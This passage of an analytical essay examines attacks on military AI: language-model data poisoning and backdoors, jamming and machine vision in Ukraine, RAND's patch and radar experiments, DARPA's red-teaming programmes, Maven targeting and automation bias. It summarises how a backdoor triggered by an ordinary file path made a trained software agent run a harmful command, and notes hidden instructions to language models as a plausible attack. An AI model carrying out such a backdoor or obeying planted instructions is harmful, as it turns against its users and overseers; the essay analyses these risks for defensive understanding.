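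The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Attack success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a developer can't count on adding clean text to prevent the attack.

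Some readers have missed the study's limits. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, yet ExecutiveGov, an American trade news site, wrote that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". Anthropic wrote in its own summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

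Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made a model run a harmful command on its user's computer, then fully trained the model as a software agent on clean data. The backdoor survived this training when 0.1 percent of the original training text was poisoned. The trigger was an ordinary file path that contained a company's name. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of prompts that included such a path. Smaller models were less susceptible.

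But 0.1 percent of that text is far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. In single training runs, the backdoor worked on 20 percent of prompts when 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned, but on only 1.4 percent with 2,500 poisoned documents. Even ten times the original 250 documents was barely enough to produce a more dangerous behaviour in a small model. The backdoor was also hard to notice, since the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

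Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker sees a fixed model and moves last. In poisoning, it is also harder for the attacker to get chosen documents into the data than to write enough of them. But the advantage only helps a defender who checks at the right point. Hu and colleagues think that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that checking each command before the agent runs it is more practical.

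Neither team poisoned a defence, but their results matter here because a force that builds a document filter or a log monitor on a commercial language model takes on whatever was in the supplier's training data. Each later update brings in more outside data. The force could avoid this by freezing the model, but enemies would then have longer to study the detector. As a compromise, it can update only from sources it controls, though it will then usually learn about new attacks later.

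### Jamming, machine vision and cable in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, a defence against drones has changed how they can be attacked, because it made developers replace one component with another. At first, pilots steered most small attack drones by radio, using live video. Both armies learned to jam the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres of flight, where the pilot needs it most. Developers responded with software that locks on to a target in the camera image and steers the drone to it after the link fails.

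Onboard vision protects a drone against the jamming that defends its target, but it also creates new weaknesses. A crew under attack could influence a human pilot's judgement only by hiding well, but now it can try to mislead the vision model. If the drone crashes, the enemy may also recover a working copy of the model.

Autonomous navigation still seems to have been an improvement. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Kateryna Bondar estimated that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. If decoys and camouflage then prevented half of those hits, 35 to 40 percent of drones would still reach their targets. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it launched from lorries against Russian bombers on their airfields in June 2025 switched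 to artificial intelligence after losing their signal.

There is less evidence that jamming has also led to more attacks on machine vision. Russian ground crews had by then been laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers for well over a year. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This cheap physical attack was probably aimed at the image-matching software in long-range missiles, which was not a response to the jamming of short-range drones. Both sides also commonly use decoys, but most of these would fool a human pilot as well as a model. It is plausible that jamming has led to more attacks on machine vision, but public evidence does not show how often those attacks work.

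Fibre-optic control lets a drone resist jamming without machine vision. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the video picture, so radio interference doesn't affect them. Russian forces used such drones in growing numbers from 2024, and by 2025 both armies flew them widely. Since the pilot still picks out the target, an enemy gains nothing by fooling a model. But the cable adds weight, limits range, and can snag or break. It may also lead an observer back towards the pilot. An army that chooses cable accepts these well-understood physical weaknesses to avoid a model's statistical weaknesses, which it may not discover before the enemy does.

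### When a defence backfires

A defence can enlarge the attack surface and still lower the risk. Suppose that an enemy has one way to hide a vehicle from a drone's software, and that it works 20 percent of the time. Adding a detector for altered images cuts this to 4 percent, but the detector has its own weakness, and attacks that exploit it succeed 6 percent of the time.

An enemy who can make only one attempt will now use the new route, and succeeds 6 percent of the time instead of 20. An enemy who tries both routes, with independent chances, succeeds at least once with probability

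1 − (0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 9.8 percent

The attack surface has grown and the risk has halved. For an enemy limited to one attempt, the detector would backfire only if the new route worked more than 20 percent of the time. For an enemy who can try both, write *b* for the old route's success before the defence and *a* for its success afterwards. The defence backfires when the new route's chance of success exceeds

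(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) = (0.20 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 16.7 percent

This leaves a wide margin, but several ordinary developments can use it up.

| Situation | Enemy's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| No detector | 20% |
| Detector, enemy tries the new route only | 6% |
| Detector, enemy tries both routes | 9.8% |
| Detector with two new routes at 6% each, enemy tries all | 15.2% |
| Detector with three new routes at 6% each, enemy tries all | 20.3% |
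| One new route at 6%, but the old route recovers to 15% | 20.1% |

A detector that needs its own model, supplier and stream of updates might give attackers three new routes. Three independent attempts at a single new route would have the same effect. The old route might also start working again, because officers who trust the detector stop checking frames themselves.

A successful attack by the new route might also do many times the damage of one by the old route, for example if the old attack hid one vehicle and the new one disables the detector on every drone. If it did more than about three and a third times the damage (0.20 / 0.06), an enemy with one attempt would do more expected harm than before.

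The percentages here are invented, and a force would rarely know the real ones. The old route's success rate is easier to estimate because it comes from attacks the force has already seen. The new route's rate depends on weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Cylance, for example, presumably didn't know that its network was biased towards a computer game. A force that assumes the new route's rate is zero because no attack has appeared will always conclude that the defence is worthwhile.

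### Do more sensors and more layers solve the problem?

Defenders rarely rely on one measure, and combining several can lower the risk even though each adds another target for attackers. Zhang and colleagues recommend merging the results of different kinds of sensor. A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera would not hide it from radar or from a system that detects its radio signals.

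If an enemy can fool each of three sensors 10 percent of the time, independently, and the system goes by majority vote, the enemy fools the system only 2.8 percent of the time. The software that combines the sensors could have a flaw of its own, but by the same formula that flaw would have to let attacks through more than 7.4 percent of the time before a single sensor would be safer. The objection is right in this form, which covers many realistic cases.

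As with layered detectors, a majority vote gives less protection when the sensors don't fail independently. Suppose that half of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a decoy with the right shape, heat and radar reflection. The enemy then beats the vote about 5.8 percent of the time. That is still better than relying on one sensor, but about two-fifths of the benefit of using three is lost. Different models that examine the same picture are likely to share more failures than different sensors do. Tramèr and Boneh point out that combining two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of change, may produce a system that is robust to neither.

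Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an accident. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software that handled the detections made things worse by discarding the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path, each time it changed its classification of her. It did this at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep that record, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

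No attacker caused the crash, but an enemy who knew of such a rule would only need to make the label keep changing, which would be easier than hiding from the sensors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend software that tracks each object over time, regardless of its current label.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which attack is easier. If the system raises an alarm whenever any of the three sensors detects a vehicle, an enemy who wants to hide one has to fool all three. If he has a 10 percent chance of fooling each sensor, he succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But an enemy using decoys has to fool only one sensor, and with the same 10 percent chance for each, he succeeds 27.1 percent of the time. Requiring all three sensors to agree reverses the two figures. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide a vehicle and left decoys to later work.

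## How far laboratory attacks carry over to the battlefield

Most of the attacks described so far succeeded in experiments, where researchers controlled what the model saw and often had a copy of the model. A crew trying to hide a tank rarely has either advantage. Sceptics argue that these attacks would be impractical in war and that a camouflage net would serve the crew better. The fullest public case for this view is the 2022 RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, whose work on shelved models and combined sensors is discussed above.

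### RAND's experiments

Zhang and colleagues imagined a near future in which US forces, called Blue, are looking for a valuable piece of equipment belonging to an enemy, Red. Blue has cameras, signals intelligence (which intercepts communications) and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along a flight path. Blue's analysts can examine only a small part of what these sources collect, so models sift it first, another program combines their detections, and people check what it reports. Red can hide the equipment so that the models miss it, or set out decoys to overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. The study covered only hiding, partly for lack of time and partly because its sponsor preferred that focus.

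It also left out attacks that alter data inside Blue's computers, because an intruder who got that far could do more destructive things than fool a model. Red therefore had to change something outside Blue's network, such as a vehicle's appearance or the sound of a radio message.

One experiment measured how much Red gains by learning about Blue's model. Blue used the small network from the shelving test, which classified 73 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Red altered the pixels of each picture, working out the changes from either the network itself or an imitation of it.

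| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10 percent, so even the attacker who knew nothing left the network nearly useless. When Red built its imitation from blurred pictures to represent a different camera, Blue's accuracy was still only 20 percent.

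These figures are a poor guide to military models. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10 pictures are very similar, which made it easy to build a close imitation of the target model. Red could also change every pixel, which a crew in the field cannot do. The experiment is evidence that attacks transfer between models, but it does not show whether Red could carry one out in the field.

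Researchers used a drone to film a Jeep in remote high desert from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On some runs, they fixed printed patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The patches were colourful patterns designed to confuse a detector. The attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors being targeted. When the researchers added the patches digitally to images from the detectors' own datasets, detection fell almost to zero.

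The printed patches were much less effective. In footage shot from about 100 feet up, they made two of the detectors register the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Military surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet and watch from much further away, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields, which is too large for any target that moves often.

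They added that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would fail on one video frame in a hundred. At 30 frames a second, Blue would see the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, an assumption stated in a note to the study. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next. It might hide a vehicle for a minute and then fail for several seconds when the drone turns. The 3.3-second figure is therefore too optimistic for Blue, though the finding about height does not depend on it.

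The detectors were also not well suited to the task. Two had not been built for desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often classified the Jeep as a building. A detector trained for the task might have resisted the patches better, and newer patches might have worked from higher altitudes.

The height limit also protects a surveillance drone more than an attack drone, which flies right up to its target, as the camera-guided drones in Ukraine do. A patch might start to work in the last 100 feet, but by then the attack drone is already on course, and at 20 metres a second it covers that distance in about a second and a half.

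### Radar, speech and combined sensors

Zhang and colleagues ran the radar test in simulation. They added the echo of a corner reflector, a cheap piece of angled metal that shows up as a bright spot, to radar images of military vehicles. Their detector scored 57 on a 100-point scale for finding and naming vehicles, but with a foot-wide reflector on each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56. A bright spot might also prompt Blue to take a closer look. Transmitters that send false radar pulses could be more effective, but they could also fool human analysts, so Red would have no reason to design them against the model alone.

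For signals intelligence, the team tested software that recognises who is speaking. It identified 82 percent of speakers correctly in unaltered recordings of Mandarin. The most sophisticated attack, which added calculated noise that a listener cannot hear, reduced this to 70 percent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. Turning down the volume reduced it to 75 percent.

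The crude methods won, but the comparison favoured them because the calculated noise came from an attack on software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. The calculated noise also failed when the team sent it over the air. However, the crude methods left traces that made it easy for Blue to tell that a recording had been tampered with, while the calculated noise was much harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues thought that attacks on speech software might be approaching operational use. They cite a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests, though those tests typically took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

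The study recommends combining different sensors. It also recommends running detectors on each camera picture at several sizes, because a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. The advice is sensible, but the team never attacked a system that combined the three sensors, so its case for combining them rests on the results for each sensor alone and on the Uber crash.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a danger to US forces than academic research implies, because other ways to hide are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The speech test partly supports this. For cameras, the conclusion is an inference, since they did not measure how well a net would have hidden the same Jeep from the same detectors. The inference is still strong, because a net also hides a vehicle from people, whereas a bright patch would draw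 their attention.

The conclusion does not extend to decoys. A decoy's maker doesn't need to calculate a fragile pattern, because a full-size dummy can look like a tank from any height at which a real tank is recognizable. Zhang and colleagues point out that Blue could train its models on the decoys it uncovers, but it would first need time to uncover them.

### What radar operators learned

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, where success depended on how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

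By one estimate, developing a countermeasure for a model under attack would take days to weeks, installing new software would take hours, and training staff in new procedures would take weeks. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to notice the attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms.

The comparison is weakest on whether the defender notices the attack. When British bombers first dropped strips of foil over Hamburg in July 1943, German radar operators could see at once that false echoes had filled their screens, but an officer whose detector misses a tank sees nothing unusual. Zhang and colleagues accept that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, and recommend support staff who watch for patterns of failure. They are more confident about the defender's response once an attack is noticed, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. The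 Go experiments described earlier suggest that retraining would stop the known attack but perhaps not a variation on it.

The attacker also lacks feedback, because a crew that isn't bombed cannot tell whether its camouflage fooled the model or no drone flew over.

Commercial suppliers now promise much faster repairs. Striveworks (2026), an American company that supplies AI software to the US Army, advertises a product that lets operators retrain or adapt a model in minutes instead of months. Even if the product works that quickly in combat, someone still has to notice that the model needs retraining or adapting.

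### What researchers have learned since 2022

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack. By March 2024, GARD was winding down and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called GARD's defences state of the art.

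*GARD*, DARPA's public summary of the programme of that name, gives no success rates for laboratory attacks. It lists a software test bed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, training material, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. Other researchers can use these to test defences, but they don't establish how well a military system would withstand an attack.

In one set of baseline results from the test bed, a defence made a speech transcription model less accurate. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports that the defence raised the model's word error rate from 10 to 13 percent on clean recordings, and from 46 to 53 percent under one attack. These baselines are meant for other researchers to improve on, so they do not represent GARD's best work.

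Defences against printed patches have had mixed results. *PAD* (2024) describes a defence that finds patches in a picture and removes them. It cut the attack's success rate to 2.27 percent on APRICOT, a 2020 dataset of photographs of printed patches. But those patches predate PAD, so they were not designed to beat it. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), PAD often missed all or most of the patch in high-resolution driving scenes, and sometimes mistook buildings for patches. The attack then succeeded about as often as it did without PAD, or more often. NAPGuard, a patch detector, also did far worse on the driving scenes than on the dataset used to train it.

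NAPGuard did better in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), where researchers used a phone to photograph 30 kinds of printed patch on real objects from 3, 6 and 9 metres. The patches fooled an undefended detector, but NAPGuard and an older method largely removed their effect. Across the defences tested, protection was weakest when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. However, the photographs were taken at ground level and from at most 9 metres (about 30 feet), a much shorter distance than the height at which RAND's patches failed.

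### SABER's field exercises

In March 2025 DARPA announced a successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), that would test attacks outdoors. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers fully controlled the data. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's public description, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in practice in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". RAND, by contrast, concluded that the risk is smaller than academics imply, although it considered only attacks that hide things.

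*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing by the programme's manager, describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless vehicle crosses rough terrain to a destination while a red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone flies a reconnaissance or strike mission, using AI to continue when jamming cuts off its pilot, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

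Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as follows:

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each rescaled for comparison, and the weights *w* add up to one. With equal weights, an elaborate attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to a quarter (*P* = 0.25), with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.8, scores about 1.8. A crude attack that only halves the speed (*P* = 0.5), with *T* and *C* both at 0.1, scores about 4.3.

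The formula therefore accounts for cost, which RAND complained that researchers ignore. But the programme's targets compare the red team with its own baseline, requiring a 20 percent improvement by the third experiment and 40 percent by the fourth. Meeting them would show that the red team had improved, but not how often an enemy would succeed. The underlying measurements of speed and mission failure would be more useful for estimating that.

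The test conditions in DARPA's SABER program are much closer to war than those of earlier studies. According to the program's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the red team's access ranges from full knowledge of the target to almost none. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, and a person supervises the machine. The red team may break into computers or interfere with radio signals, but only to make the AI itself fail. The tests will include poisoned data but not large language models.

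The programme also excludes improving the defences, although the red team will pass on its findings. The two sides will not take turns responding to each other during the tests, so SABER will reveal less about how quickly a force could recover. RAND's history suggests that this is the more important question.

Government notices record contracts awarded on 1 February 2026 to BAE Systems, for $3.89 million (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), and to Lockheed Martin, for $4.70 million (BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

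No exercise results appear to be public as of early October 2026. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-month planning stage before the first exercise. If that stage began with the February awards, the vehicle tests would run from about June 2026 until early 2027, and the drone tests until late 2027. Many of the findings may stay secret, since participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

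### Cheaper ways in

An enemy who can break into a system may not need to fool its models. Turek said in 2024 that AI systems "inherit all the cyber vulnerabilities" of other software. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that researchers have concentrated on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and development process around it. His briefing marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a typical system, and placing a patch or trigger in front of its sensors exploits only one of them.

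The US Army found ordinary security weaknesses in its Next Generation Command and Control prototype, a system that gathers battlefield data for commanders. A team led by the defence company Anduril, which included Palantir, was building it for the 4th Infantry Division. In an internal memo of September 2025, reported by Breaking Defense and Reuters the following month, an Army technology official judged the prototype "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw what, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

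Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing such problems. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Early prototypes often have gaps like these, and the memo did not report that an enemy had exploited them. The Army has since gone ahead with the wider programme. In May 2026 Striveworks announced that its work on the programme would expand to the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The company says its software had already combined intelligence from hundreds of AI systems into a single view for the 4th Infantry Division.

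While those gaps were open, an intruder with one stolen account might have read much of what the system held without designing an adversarial example. The Army might not have noticed if it could not see what users were doing. These weaknesses are easier to exploit than a model's, but they are also easier to repair, because access controls and activity logs are well understood and engineers can add them without retraining a model.

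### Which attacks would work in war?

Public evidence does not yet establish that any attack designed against a model has changed the outcome of a military operation. This is limited reassurance, because armies keep such incidents secret and a victim may never notice one. The table separates what armies have done in war from what researchers have shown elsewhere.

| Attack | Best public evidence | Status in the field |
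|---|---|---|
| Jamming and ordinary hacking | Long use in war | Proven, but does not depend on AI |
| Decoys and improvised cover | Long use against people; US official's remarks on tyres laid on Russian bombers | Proven against people, plausible against models |
| Printed patches at close range | Tests at 3 to 9 metres | Plausible, mainly against ground robots |
| Printed patches against high-flying cameras | RAND's drone trial | Unproven, and impractical for moving vehicles |
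| Reflectors aimed at radar models | RAND's simulation | Unproven |
| Disguised speech | Laboratory tests | Plausible |
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Civilian cases and experiments | Unproven |
| Hidden instructions to language models | Attacks on civilian systems | Plausible |

RAND's objection is strongest for attacks that have to survive distance, weather and a moving camera. It is much weaker for hidden instructions, because a document that reaches an intelligence cell can contain the exact text that worked in the laboratory. The enemy still has to get the document collected and past any filters, but it does not have to print a pattern as large as a football field. SABER will not test this attack because it excludes language models.

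## What dependence on automated decisions means

A hidden instruction that falsifies one morning summary does little harm to a headquarters whose officers also read the intercepts themselves, but it could do a great deal of harm to one that has nobody left to read them. The terms "use", "reliance" and "dependence" describe this difference, although people often treat them as synonyms. Removing the system for a day and seeing what the force can still do shows which term applies.

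A military force depends on an automated system if its work would no longer meet the needs of the mission without the system. If the work would become slower or worse but still meet those needs, the force relies on the system. If the work would go on much as before, the force only uses it.

### A day without the system

Suppose a targeting cell of 20 officers loses the software that merges its drone video, radar images and intercepts. The drones and radios still work, so the officers go back to reading each source on its own screen. They can probably still find and strike a few targets, but they will fall far short if that day's plan calls for a thousand strikes. The cell therefore goes from relying on its software to depending on it when the plan calls for more strikes than the officers can manage without it.

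An air-defence battery depends on automation to defend against ballistic missiles. A missile first tracked 90 kilometres away and closing at 1,500 metres a second arrives in 60 seconds. A crew working by hand could not cope with several such missiles at once, however well trained, but it might cope with one slow aircraft. The battery may therefore use automation against aircraft without depending on it.

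If a logistics office loses its forecasts of spare-part demand for a day, it will send out what it planned the day before, and hardly anyone will notice. After a month without them, the wrong parts might be piling up at the front. A one-day test is therefore too short to show how much slow work like this depends on automated forecasts.

The test also covers only one kind of failure, the loss of the system. A system that keeps running but gives wrong answers can do harm even if nobody depends on it. Officers who could manage without the software, but normally act on its output unchecked, will act on false output too.

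### From sensor to strike

In an automated decision cycle, software performs most of the steps from sensing to action. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how it works from official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents.

Drones, satellites and radars collect the data. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Maven places the target on a shared map, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on video. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can then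 process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow.

In this cycle, commanders still choose which kinds of target matter most, how much doubt to accept, and whether to strike. The choice of how much doubt to accept gets less attention than it should. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each suspect flagged by Lavender, a program that searches databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that those reports were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

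At other steps, a person only confirms the software's answer. An analyst who sees a labeled box, or an officer who sees a ranked list of aircraft, starts from that answer and needs a reason to reject it. Whether they can really check it depends on how much time they have. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds, so if ten officers had shared the approvals, they would have had about 14 minutes for each.

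The average combines very different review times, because planners had probably studied many of those sites long before the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military currently uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. A known headquarters may have had weeks of review, while a mobile missile launcher may have had only minutes.

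Analysts check the objects a model has flagged but rarely the images in which it found nothing, because there are too many images to review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. An enemy who sets out a decoy therefore has to fool both the model and an analyst, but if the enemy hides a vehicle from the model, an analyst may never look at the image unless another sensor detects the vehicle.

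### How far adoption has gone

Nearly all the public figures on Maven come from people with a stake in it, or from writers who could not check them independently.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the war's first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS, without naming a source |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days | White House (official), cited by Klare |
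| More than 20,000 users in May 2025 | Press reports, cited by CSIS |
| Users doubling every six months for over two years | Palantir (vendor) |
| About 80,000 users a year later | CSIS, by inference from the two figures above |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An unnamed official, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson |
| About 20 staff matching a cell that had over 2,000 | CSET, from exercises in 2023 and 2024 |

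None of these figures is an error rate. The White House number also counts everything US forces struck, including targets people found without Maven.

The staffing comparison comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which CSIS quotes. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Its targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the support of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues restate this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the passage in CSIS compares staff numbers. It also compares an exercise with a war, in which the enemy tries to deceive the targeting cell.

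The Pentagon has made Maven harder to give up. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office was to take it over by 8 April. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, but public sources contain little information about how much NATO headquarters rely on it.

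Klare reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets in Iran and helping to choose the weapons. Maven's role in the campaign's worst known mistake is disputed. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Klare writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, while officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. An outdated map could mislead a human planner as easily as a program, so the case is weak evidence for or against AI.

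A political dispute in early 2026 came close to testing what happens when part of Maven is removed. Maven's language-model functions ran on Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic refused to give up contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that his department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch to others. The long deadline suggests that officials did not think a sudden removal was workable. Even a sudden removal might not have stopped targeting, because Maven's computer-vision models came from elsewhere.

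An enemy would give no notice before cutting off a military's access to its models. The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so units would lose them if their network connection were cut.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject an aid that deserves their trust.

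*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on this dependence. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

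People changed their answers 23 percent of the time, and how they responded to the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. In the statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after the algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 percent for those with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more trusting than very little or a lot does, although the differences are less than 10 percentage points.

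Switching is not in itself a bias, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The participants were also not soldiers, though Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in because the task was simple and needed no special background.

Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

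Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so needed less advice. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. Both groups were also looking at pictures in a survey, and a tired officer with many targets to assess during a war might behave quite differently.

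Kahn and colleagues cite an older review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is troubling for a force with good software. After a long run of correct outputs, people come to see checking as a waste of time. An attacker could exploit this by waiting to interfere with a system until its errors would matter.

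In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. People also failed, because the established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Crews need those settings because they cannot fight off ballistic missiles by hand, but a crew that leaves them on also relies on them to deal with aircraft, including friendly ones.

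Overriding the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An order to distrust the software would therefore not have prevented this shootdown, although it would have made the Patriot accidents less likely.

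### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN made public an alarming recent case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

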